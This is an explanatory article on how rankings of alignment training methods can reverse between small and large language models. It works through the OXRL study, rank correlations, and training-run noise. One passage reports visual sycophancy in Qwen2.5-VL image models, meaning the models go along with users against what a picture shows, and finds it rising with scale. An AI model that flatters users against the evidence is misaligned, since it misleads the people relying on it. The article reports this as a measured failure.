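# Detecting rank reversals between alignment methods across model scales

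## What a rank reversal is, and the study used as the example

An alignment method is a training procedure for changing how an AI model behaves, for instance to make a chatbot follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers apply it after a language model's main training on large amounts of text, so it is also called post-training. A rank reversal happens when one method beats another on small models but loses to it on larger ones. Size usually means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A 1.5B model has 1.5 billion parameters.

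Researchers compare methods mostly on small models, because large ones cost too much. In the OXRL study, a comparison of post-training algorithms by Xiaoyi Li from March 2026, the simplest kind of training run took 14 minutes on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) at 1.5B parameters and about five and a half hours at 7B. Small models therefore let researchers try more methods and settings, and repeat more runs, in the same computing time. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six algorithms that learn from preferences across three model families, all with models of 3B to 4B parameters. It lists as a limitation that the patterns may not carry over to production models of 70B or more.

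Testing alignment methods on a 1.5B model can show which method to use on a 70B model even if the scores differ, as long as the methods rank in the same order. If method A beats method B at 1.5B but loses to it at 70B, the small experiment picked the wrong method, and the team that ran it cannot tell from its own data. A safety team may also drop a method at the small scale that would have worked on the model it wanted to make safe.

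### An early case: the alignment tax

In April 2022, Anthropic published a well-known example, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues). The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models of a range of sizes, up to 52B parameters. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. To find out how RLHF affected ordinary abilities, Bai and colleagues compared each RLHF model with the same model before RLHF on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion.

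RLHF made the small models worse. It improved the 13B and 52B models when the prompt contained no worked examples (zero-shot), but with a few examples (few-shot), they only matched the original models. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, RLHF again lowered the scores of small models and raised those of larger ones, though the 3B model is missing from that result because its training was unstable.

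Such a loss is usually called an alignment tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, defines it as an additional cost for aligning the model, and points out that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. So a researcher in 2022 who had only small models would have measured a high tax and might well have advised against RLHF. Bai and colleagues caution in a footnote that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

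This rank reversal is slightly unusual because one of the two "methods" is to apply no alignment training. The paper also gives reasons to be careful about the cause. Crowdworkers gave their feedback mainly in conversations with 52B models, so the training data may have suited the large models better. The multiple-choice format of the tests raised the scores of large models and lowered those of small ones, which may have made the improvement with size look more sudden than it was. The gains for the largest models were also modest. On HumanEval, a base code model with a good prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model.

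Later work has found more evidence for the tax than for the change of sign. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the tax grew as RLHF raised the reward, and averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave the best compromise. *Safety Tax* (2025) found a tax in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Safety training restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes another training recipe to avoid that loss, so the problem evidently remained.

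There is less evidence on how the tax depends on size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, surveyed reported trends in safety properties as models grow. For the alignment tax, the survey still relies on the 2022 result and its predecessor, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). That earlier paper found that modest interventions brought more benefit as models grew and did not harm the performance of large ones, although the tax on one benchmark, Lambada, did not depend on size. A narrow but more recent result comes from *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), which found that stories by language models are more predictable, word by word, than stories by professional writers, and that instruction tuning increases this difference. In the OLMo and Gemma families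 of open models, tuning adds less to the difference as the models grow, but its effect does not become a benefit.

### Gaps, reversals and margins

Take two methods, A and B, and apply both to the same base models at several sizes. Each size is a scale point. The gap at scale point N is

$$g(N) = \text{score of A at } N - \text{score of B at } N$$

so a positive gap means that A is ahead. A rank reversal between two scale points is a change in the sign of g. Scale can do plenty of other things to the gap that leave the order alone. If A leads by 6 points at 1.5B and by 1 point at 7B, the gap has narrowed and A is still the better method. Statisticians speak of an interaction between method and scale whenever the gap depends on scale, and of a crossover interaction when the effect is large enough to change the sign. The creative-writing result is a narrowing gap. The zero-shot result of 2022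 is a crossover, while on the few-shot tests the very same large models only drew level.

Canale gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a crossover can be predicted from how the gap changes across small model sizes. A method's burden is the effort it takes to bring a model of size N up to a fixed safety target. If the burden is a sum of terms that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing term contributes little at small N but dominates at large N. A curve fitted to small models therefore underestimates how quickly the burden will rise.

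This can produce a rank reversal. In a made-up example, suppose A's burden is $10\sqrt{N} + 0.1N^{1.5}$ and B's is $12\sqrt{N}$, where N is model size as a multiple of the smallest model's and a lower burden is better.

| Size N | Burden of A | Burden of B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 34.8 | 37.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 200 | 120 | −80 |

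A team that stopped at N = 10 would have three sizes, the same winner at each, and a lead that grows in absolute terms. It would still be wrong about N = 100. (The ratio of the two burdens does drift towards 1 over the first three sizes, so a careful analyst might get suspicious, but only after choosing to look at ratios.)

With more than two methods, each pair has its own gap, and a reversal can occur anywhere in the ranking. A swap between first and second place changes which method a developer should use. A swap between fourth and fifth place does not, but it can still matter to somebody who uses the small-scale test to eliminate the weakest candidates before spending money on the rest, because the method that finishes last at the small scale is never tested at the large one.

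A real change of sign can still be too small to matter in practice. The practical margin is the smallest gap that would change which method one uses, and researchers have to set it before they see the results so that they can't choose a value that favors their finding. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) did this when studying how preference training affects one 4B model on three tasks about financial filings. The margin was 5 percentage points, or 8 of the 160 questions in each task. Accuracy on extracting facts fell by 0.55 points, and the data ruled out a change of more than 5 points. Accuracy on sorting queries into categories fell by 30 points. Accuracy on writing structured calls to a software tool fell by 3.52 points, which is within the margin, but the uncertainty around that figure extended past 5 points, so Yuan could not conclude that the ability was preserved.

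Yuan admits that the 5-point margin was a matter of judgement. A sensible margin depends on the resources the methods require and the consequences of an error. In the OXRL study, the highest-scoring method at 1.5B led the simplest one by 3.6 points but took about six times as long to train. Some developers would accept the longer training for that gain and others would not, and they express that preference in the margin they choose.

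Statistical significance cannot replace the margin. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* found that nearly every comparison between the smallest and largest base models in a family was statistically significant, although the differences were close to zero. With 70 to 120 stories, each scored under both models, a test can detect a difference too small to act on.

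### True scores and measured scores

A rank reversal is defined in terms of true scores, which nobody observes. A method's true score at a scale point is its average over all possible training runs, all reasonable wordings of the questions and all questions of that type. A real study has a few runs, usually one wording and a fixed list of questions, so the gap it measures between two methods differs from the true gap by chance. An observed reversal is a change in the sign of the measured gap, and it can occur without a true reversal.

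Chance reversals are more likely when the methods are close in performance. Suppose A is truly better by half a point at both model sizes, and chance shifts each measured gap by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The two measured gaps will then have opposite signs about 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the methods were equally good. With a true gap of 5 points, this falls to about 1%.

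Some of the luck comes from training. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new parameters. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models, which get different scores. Luck also comes from the prompt, the full text the model receives, including the wording of the question and the template around it. A model may answer a question correctly in one template and wrongly in another. The choice of test items, the individual questions, is another source of luck. A benchmark is a sample of all the questions its makers could have written, and another sample would have suited one of the methods a little better or worse.

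The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would show if somebody repeated the study many times. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of test items alone is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 80% correct on 1,319 questions, that is 1.1 percentage points. The estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, in this case from 77.8% to 82.2%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The formula leaves out variation from seeds and prompts, so an interval that included it would be wider, sometimes by a lot.

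### What a claim has to specify

A claim about a rank reversal, such as "method B overtakes method A at scale", can be checked only if it specifies the methods, the model family, the range of scales, the metric and the rule for tuning.

The result of a comparison depends on which methods are compared. In the 2022 case, the RLHF model scored higher on HumanEval than the bare 52B model, but not higher than a model with a good prompt. The model family also matters because families differ in training data and architecture, so a 7B model from one developer and a 70B model from another differ in far more than size. A claim about models from 1.5B to 7B may not hold at 70B, as the burden example shows.

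Canale cites a preprint on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of image-reading models, in which two failures moved in opposite directions between 7B and 72B. The tendency to answer from the text and ignore the picture fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. Visual sycophancy, roughly the tendency to go along with the user against what the picture shows, rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Whether the models improved with scale therefore depends on the metric. Canale concludes that a scaling trend is specific to a combination of risk, method and evaluation, and the same must hold for a difference between two trends.

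The tuning rule is the procedure for choosing each method's settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* argues that researchers usually test preference methods with different training recipes, so readers cannot tell which design choice produced the better score. Varying the model size adds another problem, because a setting that suits a method at one size may not suit it at another.

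### The OXRL study

OXRL is Li's software framework, which implements 51 post-training algorithms on shared infrastructure. The main comparison covers eight of them on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. Each run started from the Instruct version of the model, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and went through the training data three times. The study took about 240 training runs, including side experiments. Li estimates that the computing time cost around $705, which is low enough that other researchers could afford to repeat the study.

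The main test is GSM8K, a set of 1,319 primary-school arithmetic word problems, each with a single number as its answer. One percentage point is about 13 problems. The models had also trained on problems of this kind. Developers use the same algorithms for alignment, but the gap in this study is in arithmetic performance and doesn't measure safety.

Five of the eight methods have results at both 1.5B and 7B:

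- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce reference answers piece by piece.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point.
- Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the same pairs and the same frozen copy, but aims at a fixed distance between the two answers.
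- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs and learns from single answers that carry the label good or bad.
- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) returns to pairs, does without the frozen copy, and compares the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) in the two answers.

The three methods that use pairs differ in their loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For DPO, let $r$ be the log-probability of an answer under the model in training minus its log-probability under the frozen copy. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(\beta(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}))$, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β is a constant. This loss keeps falling as the difference $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$ grows, however large it gets. IPO uses a squared error instead, $(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which is smallest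 when the difference is $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$. SimPO keeps the logistic form but replaces $r$ with the average log-probability per token. It also subtracts a constant γ inside σ, so the chosen answer's average must exceed the rejected answer's by a minimum amount before the loss gets small.

The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each method got right under strict-match scoring, which accepts an answer only in the required format.

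| Method | Score at 1.5B | Rank at 1.5B | Score at 7B | Rank at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 1 | 76.4 | 5 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 2 | 81.4 | 3 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 3 | 80.2 | 4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 4 | 83.9 | 2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 5 | 85.8 | 1 |

The 1.5B scores are averages over three runs with different seeds. The 7B scores effectively come from one run per method, because a software fault made runs with different seeds identical.

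Li calls the result a complete ranking inversion and attributes it to model scale. SFT leads SimPO by 15.7 points at 1.5B but trails it by 9.4 at 7B, a swing of 25 points, which is large enough to act on in almost any practical setting. A team that tested at 1.5B and discarded the worst performer would have discarded the method that ranked first at 7B. Li therefore advises developers to use SFT at 1.5B and below, use SimPO at 7B and above, and check any choice of method at the size they plan to deploy.

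"Complete" slightly overstates the inversion, because a complete one would swap every pair of methods, and IPO stays about one point above KTO at both sizes. The winner at 1.5B was also the best of only five methods. SGRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates its own solutions and learns from which of them are correct, scored 58.0 at 1.5B, higher than all five. Li did not run SGRPO at 3B or 7B because each run needed two GPUs, so the study cannot show whether SimPO would have overtaken it at those sizes.

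Most of the 25-point swing comes from the drop in SFT's gain, from 23 points at 1.5B to 0.6 at 7B. SimPO's gain rose only from about 7.5 points to 10, so its move from last to first owes more to that drop than to its own improvement. The gains Li reports imply that the starting model scored about 31% at 1.5B and about 76% at 7B. Any method had less room to improve the 7B model, so equal gains in points don't mean the same thing at the two sizes.

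The other two sizes are less helpful. At 0.5B, SFT and DPO both score 34.0%, and IPO is within a point of them. At 3B, IPO has no score, and in the runs Li made after repairing the fault, the other four methods rank in the same order as at 1.5B: SFT, KTO, DPO, SimPO. All four score below 20%, far worse than the smaller model, for reasons related to the format of the answers. If the order did change, it changed between 3B and 7B, where the main comparison also switched from updating the whole model to LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters.

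Li also reports that the order changes between benchmarks. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, SimPO at 1.5B came second of five instead of last. But the five scores lie between 26.5% and 27.0%, and these differences seem too small to matter in practice.

The GSM8K result is much larger than that, but it is still open to doubt. Each method had only one effective run at 7B, so a second run might change the order of DPO, IPO and KTO, or reverse SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO. Strict match marks a correct number in the wrong format as a failure, so the new order may partly reflect formatting rather than arithmetic. Li used the same learning rate for all methods at all sizes, and perhaps SFT came last at 7B because that rate no longer suited it. Li also compared all five methods at only two sizes, in one model family, and changed the training technique between them. It is unclear how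 many sizes, and how many runs at each, would be needed to separate the effect of scale from these other factors.

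## Measuring how far two rankings agree

Li called the OXRL result a complete ranking inversion, although one pair of methods kept its order. A rank correlation replaces such descriptions with a number, usually between −1 and 1. Researchers can use this number to compare studies and to ask how often noise alone would produce the same result.

### Tau, rho and decision accuracy

Kendall's tau is a count of pairs. Take every pair of methods and check whether the same method wins at both sizes. If it does, the pair is concordant, and if the winner changes, the pair is discordant. With n methods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

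$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where C is the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant ones. Tau is 1 for two identical rankings and −1 when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

Five methods make ten pairs. In the OXRL scores from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), IPO beats KTO at both 1.5B and 7B, but the winner changes between the two scales in the other nine pairs. Tau is therefore (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.

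Spearman's rho uses the number of places each method moves. If $d_i$ is the difference between method i's two ranks, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Between 1.5B and 7B, SFT falls four places, SimPO climbs four, DPO climbs two, and IPO and KTO each drop one. The squared changes add up to 38, so rho is 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. Squaring gives the most weight to the methods that move furthest. Rho also tends to lie further from zero than tau on the same data, so a rho from one study is not directly comparable with a tau from another.

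Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models pick the right winner. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, a study of how well small models predict the best training data for larger ones, define it as

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(A,B)\in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign} g_{\text{small}} = \operatorname{sign} g_{\text{target}}\big]$$

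where P is the set of all pairs, g is the gap between A and B, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the signs match and 0 otherwise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, show that without ties tau is simply twice the decision accuracy minus 1. For OXRL the decision accuracy is 0.1. A developer who used the 1.5B scores to choose between two of these methods for a 7B model would have chosen correctly for one pair in ten, and would have done better with a coin.

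### Ties and top-weighted versions

SFT and DPO both score 33.97% at 0.5B. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the common measures differ in how they treat it. Between 0.5B and 1.5B, the five methods give seven concordant pairs, two discordant pairs and this one tie.

- Tau-a keeps all ten pairs in the denominator and gives 5/10 = 0.5. It cannot reach 1 when there are ties, even if the two rankings are identical.
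- Tau-b divides by $\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}$, where $n_0$ is the number of pairs and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of ties in each ranking. It gives 5/√(9 × 10) = 0.53.
- Goodman and Kruskal's gamma drops the tied pairs and gives 5/9 = 0.56.
- Decision accuracy, by the formula above, counts the tie as an error and gives 0.7. The conversion from tau-a would have given 0.75.

These differences are small, but they grow with the number of ties, so a study should name the version it uses.

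All of these measures treat a swap at the top of the ranking like a swap at the bottom. With five methods, tau is 0.8 whether the top two or the bottom two change places. For developers who care more about the top, weighted versions of tau multiply each pair by a weight $w_{ij}$ before adding up:

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is +1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) favours weights that fall off hyperbolically, so that a method at rank r gets roughly 1/r, and the weight of a pair can be the sum of its two methods' weights. With these weights, a swap of the top two methods among five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67, whereas a swap of the bottom two lowers it only to 0.90.

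*Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) points out that in long rankings, multiplying the two weights instead of adding them gives almost no weight to an exchange between a top method and a low one, because the low rank makes the product negligible. SFT and SimPO exchanged first and last place, so the additive version suits the study of reversals better. Weighting changes little in the OXRL case because almost every pair flipped. The additive weighted tau is −0.82 with ranks from 1.5B and −0.87 with ranks from 7B. A team that uses small models to eliminate the weakest candidates should put the heavier weights at the bottom.

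### More than two sizes

With several sizes, one can calculate tau for each pair of sizes and put the results in a matrix. Li has no 3B score for IPO, so the matrix for all four OXRL sizes covers SFT, KTO, DPO and SimPO. The matrix uses tau-b because of the tie at 0.5B.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| 1.5B | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3B | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
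| 7B | −0.55 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The ranking at 7B differs from those at the other three sizes, which roughly agree. Without IPO, the 7B ranking is the exact reverse of the 1.5B ranking, so tau depends on which methods are compared. The 0.55 is less informative than it seems, because at 0.5B the four methods other than SimPO (including IPO) are within 0.7 points of each other, or about nine questions out of 1,319. Li also tested the 0.5B models without worked examples in the prompt, but the 1.5B and 7B models with eight.

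Kendall's W summarizes all the sizes in one number. Add up each method's ranks over the m sizes, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

W is 1 if every model size gives the same ranking and 0 if all the methods have the same rank total. The rank totals for the four OXRL methods are 7.5 for SFT, 9.5 for DPO, 10 for KTO and 13 for SimPO. This makes S 15.5 and W 0.19, or 0.20 after correcting for the tie. For the three smaller sizes alone, W would be 0.84.

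W has two weaknesses for studying reversals. It cannot be negative, so a perfect reversal between two sizes gives W = 0, which usually means no overall agreement. It also ignores the order of the sizes, which the matrix keeps. Swapping the 3B and 7B results would leave W unchanged, even though it could turn a single change at the largest size into a ranking that flips back and forth, and these two patterns need different explanations.

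### Why random order is the wrong null hypothesis

Statistical software usually reports a p-value alongside tau. It is the probability of a tau at least this far from zero if the two rankings were unrelated and every order was equally likely. For small n, one can calculate it by counting orders. Five methods have 120 possible orders. One is a complete reversal and four differ from it by one swap of neighbours, so five orders give a tau of −0.8 or lower. Another five give 0.8 or higher. The two-sided p-value for the OXRL result is therefore 10/120 = 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

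With four methods, a two-sided permutation test on the rankings cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. Full reversal and perfect agreement are the two most extreme of the 24 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or about 0.083. Even a full reversal would therefore be insignificant on this test, however large the gaps between methods and however many runs the study included.

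Testing tau against random order cannot settle whether a reversal is real, because hardly anybody believes the two rankings are unrelated. Someone who doubts a reversal thinks that the methods have one fixed order and that noise scrambled the measured ranking. Suppose 25 candidates give a tau of 0.6. Under random order, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the result would be more than four standard deviations from zero. The rankings are clearly related, yet 60 of the 300 pairs changed order, and the test cannot show whether any of those changes were real. A tau of 0.4 among five methods is far from significant, but that doesn't show the order is unstable, because a stable order with some noise could easily produce it.

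### A fixed order with noise

Consider one pair of methods whose true gap is g > 0 at both sizes. The measured gap at each size is g plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard error s. It has the correct sign with probability

$$p = \Phi(g/s)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The measured signs differ if the study gets one size right and the other wrong. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p), so the chance of an observed reversal is

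$$2p(1-p)$$

A pair adds +1 to C − D when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Its expected contribution to tau is therefore

$$1 - 2 \cdot 2p(1-p) = 1 - 4p + 4p^2 = (2p-1)^2$$

| True gap, in standard errors | Chance of an observed reversal | Expected contribution to tau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | 12% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.99 |

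If the true gap between every pair of methods were one standard error, the expected tau would be about 0.47 even though nothing changed with scale. The standard error in this table is for the gap, which combines the noise in two scores. If the scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the gap is about 2.8 points.

The contribution is a square, so it is never negative. If the standard errors or the gaps differ between the two sizes but the true order stays the same, the contribution becomes $(2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$, which cannot be negative either. Independent noise can pull the expected tau down to zero but no further. A strongly negative tau thus needs either a lucky draw or a systematic cause, and the systematic cause does not have to be scale. (Tuning and answer format are also candidates in the OXRL study.)

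Li's results illustrate the zero end of the table, with a rank correlation of 0.0 between the GSM8K and MATH rankings of five methods at 1.5B. The MATH scores span 0.54 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of test items alone. Part of that error cancels when the scores are compared, because all five methods answered the same problems. Even so, a correlation near zero is roughly what one would expect if the methods were equally good at MATH, so it is weak evidence that the order depends on the benchmark.

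### Simulating the null for a whole set of methods

To get the expected tau for a set of methods, average the contributions of all the pairs. This works even though the pairs overlap, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. The probability of an extreme tau is harder to work out by formula, but a simulation gives it easily:

1. Choose one true score for each method. The differences between these scores stay fixed across sizes.
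2. Choose a standard error for each score at each size.
3. For each size, add a random normal error to every true score and rank the methods.
4. Calculate tau between the two simulated rankings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten thousand times, and count how often the simulated tau is as low as the observed one.

For the OXRL study, the calculation treats the measured 1.5B scores as the true ones. The spread between seeds at 1.5B, pooled over the five methods, is about 1.5 points, and the choice of test items adds about 1.4, so a single run has a standard error of about 2 points. This slightly overstates the error in the 1.5B scores, which are averages of three runs. Using 2 points throughout, the expected tau is about 0.66. SimPO's four pairs contribute almost exactly 1 each because SimPO scores so far below the other methods. IPO and KTO, which are 1.1 points apart, contribute only 0.09.

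An observed tau of −0.8 is far below 0.66. For nine of the ten pairs to flip, SimPO would have to change places with SFT or IPO, and the chance of noise this size causing that is less than two in a million. Ten thousand simulations would almost certainly contain no such case.

Noise spreads scores out, so measured gaps tend to be wider than true gaps, and the 1.5B scores may make the null hypothesis look less plausible than it is. The opposite extreme is to assume that all five methods are equally good, which is hard to square with SimPO scoring more than 10 points below every other method at 1.5B. Under that assumption, every order is equally likely, and a tau of −0.8 or lower turns up in 5 of 120 orders, or 4%.

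A compromise is to treat each method's average score across the two sizes as its true score, which gives an expected tau of 0.31. SFT would then truly lead SimPO by 3.1 points at both sizes, and noise would have had to shift the measured gap by 12.5 points in opposite directions at 1.5B and 7B, with each shift more than four standard errors. A simulation should therefore try several sets of true scores and check gap sizes as well as tau. Seed and item noise can't plausibly explain the change between SFT and SimPO, whichever true scores one assumes.

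### How well small models rank candidates in practice

DataDecide, which appeared in April 2025, is one of the largest tests of whether rankings carry over between model sizes. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora (collections of training text), 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. A full run used 100 tokens per parameter, but to save computing time they stopped the second and third runs early at every size below 1B. At 1B they completed all three runs and used the average score to decide which corpus was better, because scores at that size could vary between seeds by as much as 2 points.

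The ranking by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 150M parameters predicted the winner at 1B for about 80% of pairs, or a tau of about 0.6. More elaborate predictions based on several model sizes did no better with the same amount of compute.

The 80% success rate alone doesn't show that any of the remaining 20% were true reversals. Magnusson and colleagues reason that true reversals were relatively rare, because a ranking at one size can't anticipate a real crossover. The measured trends cross frequently, but the researchers concede that crossovers are hard to tell from noise in the evaluation. By the formula above, decision accuracy would also be 80% if every pair had a true gap of 1.2 standard errors at both sizes and no pair ever crossed. Real gaps vary a lot, so this doesn't prove that there were no crossovers.

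Heineman and colleagues tested the role of noise with the same 25 corpora. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation of a model's score near the end of training. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither the spread nor the fluctuation predicted it well alone. From 150M to 1B, decision accuracy was 93% on ARC Easy (school science questions), 55% on SocialIQA (questions about social situations), and 46% on GSM8K, so tau ranged from 0.86 to −0.08. Models this small can hardly solve GSM8K problems, so their scores on it are almost entirely noise. A tau near zero on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that the best corpus changes with scale.

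These figures come from choosing pretraining data and may not transfer to alignment methods, which start from a model that already has most of its abilities. The same caution applies to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which drew on more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the small models' rankings of data recipes agreed only modestly with those of the large target models, with a Spearman correlation below 0.75. Lowering the small models' learning rates improved agreement on nearly all metrics, so some of the disagreement came from the learning rates used.

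Evidence on post-training is much thinner, and some of it is indirect. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, for a larger model from the same family. The approach relies on the settings ranking similarly on both models. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 88.2% with the settings from this search, 86.9% with those from a search without the small model, and 83.5% with those a standard software package recommends.

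The higher score suggests that the small model helped find good settings, but it doesn't measure how often the two models would rank a pair of settings the same way. All the settings also belong to one method. A setting that makes training unstable on a small model may well do so on a large one, which would help the ranking carry over, but different methods have different losses and may respond to scale differently.

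Few published studies measure how well rankings of alignment methods agree across model sizes. Li cites a 2025 benchmark by Spangher and colleagues that covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, all at a single scale, so it could not have detected a reversal. One study with a tau of −0.8 cannot establish how often these rankings change, but it does show that developers shouldn't take the 80% from DataDecide as a typical success rate for alignment methods.

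### What the correlation hides

Tau treats all flips alike. The OXRL gaps behind the −0.8 are very unequal:

| Pair (A − B) | Gap at 1.5B | Gap at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT − SimPO | +15.7 | −9.4 |
| KTO − SimPO | +12.5 | −5.6 |
| IPO − SimPO | +13.6 | −4.5 |
| SFT − DPO | +5.3 | −7.4 |
| DPO − SimPO | +10.4 | −2.0 |
| SFT − IPO | +2.1 | −4.9 |
| SFT − KTO | +3.2 | −3.8 |
| KTO − DPO | +2.1 | −3.6 |
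| IPO − DPO | +3.2 | −2.5 |
| IPO − KTO | +1.1 | +1.1 |

With a practical margin of 5 points, only three pairs have a gap that matters at both sizes: SFT and SimPO, KTO and SimPO, and SFT and DPO. All three reversed. In each of the other six flips, the gap is too small to matter at one or both sizes. Some of these flips are also fragile. A second 7B run that put DPO ahead of SimPO would change tau to −0.6, and one that put KTO ahead of IPO would change it to −1. Neither would affect the reversal between SFT and SimPO.

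The correlation also doesn't measure how many points a wrong choice loses. A developer who picked SFT because it won at 1.5B would lose 9.4 points at 7B compared with SimPO. Taking more than one method forward reduces the loss, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* evaluates small experiments by how far the best of their top k candidates falls short of the true best. In the OXRL study, taking forward the top two or three methods at 1.5B cuts the loss to 4.5 points because they include IPO. Taking the top four adds DPO and cuts it to 2.0 points.

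## Noise from training runs

The simulations above used a spread of about 1.5 points between training runs that differ only in seed. That figure comes from fifteen OXRL runs, all at 1.5B. The study did not measure the spread at 7B, where the new ranking appears.

### What differs between two runs

The seed affects training in several places, which depend on the method.

A model trained from scratch starts with random values in every parameter. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so only the parameters that a method adds can have random initial values. LoRA adds pairs of small matrices and initializes one matrix in each pair randomly. Full fine-tuning usually adds no parameters, so the order of the data is the main source of randomness.

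Reinforcement learning has another source of noise, because the model learns from answers it samples itself. *WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that locate buttons and fields on a screen, is unusually clear about what its seed controlled: the choice of 8,000 training prompts, their order, and the sampling of answers. All three runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). During evaluation, the model always chose the most probable next token, so any difference in scores came from training. The best model's accuracy varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points across the three seeds, depending on the test.

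The choice of checkpoint also affects the measured score. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues found that 1B models' scores on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. If those scores were independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.4 points. Picking the best of five such checkpoints by test score would then add about half a point by luck, which would bias the gap between two methods if only one method's checkpoint were picked this way.

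### The seed fault in the OXRL study

Repeated runs measure noise only if they really differ. In the OXRL study, most of them didn't. Li traced the fault to the code that shuffles the training data:

1. Each run received its own training seed.
2. The framework shuffled the data with DistributedSampler, a component of the software library PyTorch. This component has a separate seed, which stays at 0 unless the programmer passes it another value, and OXRL did not pass one.
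3. Every run therefore saw the training examples in the same order.
4. Full fine-tuning started from the same finished model each time, with no new parameters to fill with random values.
5. The calculations were deterministic, so the same start and the same order produced the same model, byte for byte.

DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% under all three seeds. A standard deviation of zero looks like a very precise measurement in a results table, and Li's main table still has "±0.0" next to three of the 7B scores. Among the supervised and preference methods, only IPO at 0.5B varied across seeds, scoring 34.19% under one and 34.65% under the other two. The three SGRPO runs at 1.5B also differed, presumably because that method samples its own solutions.

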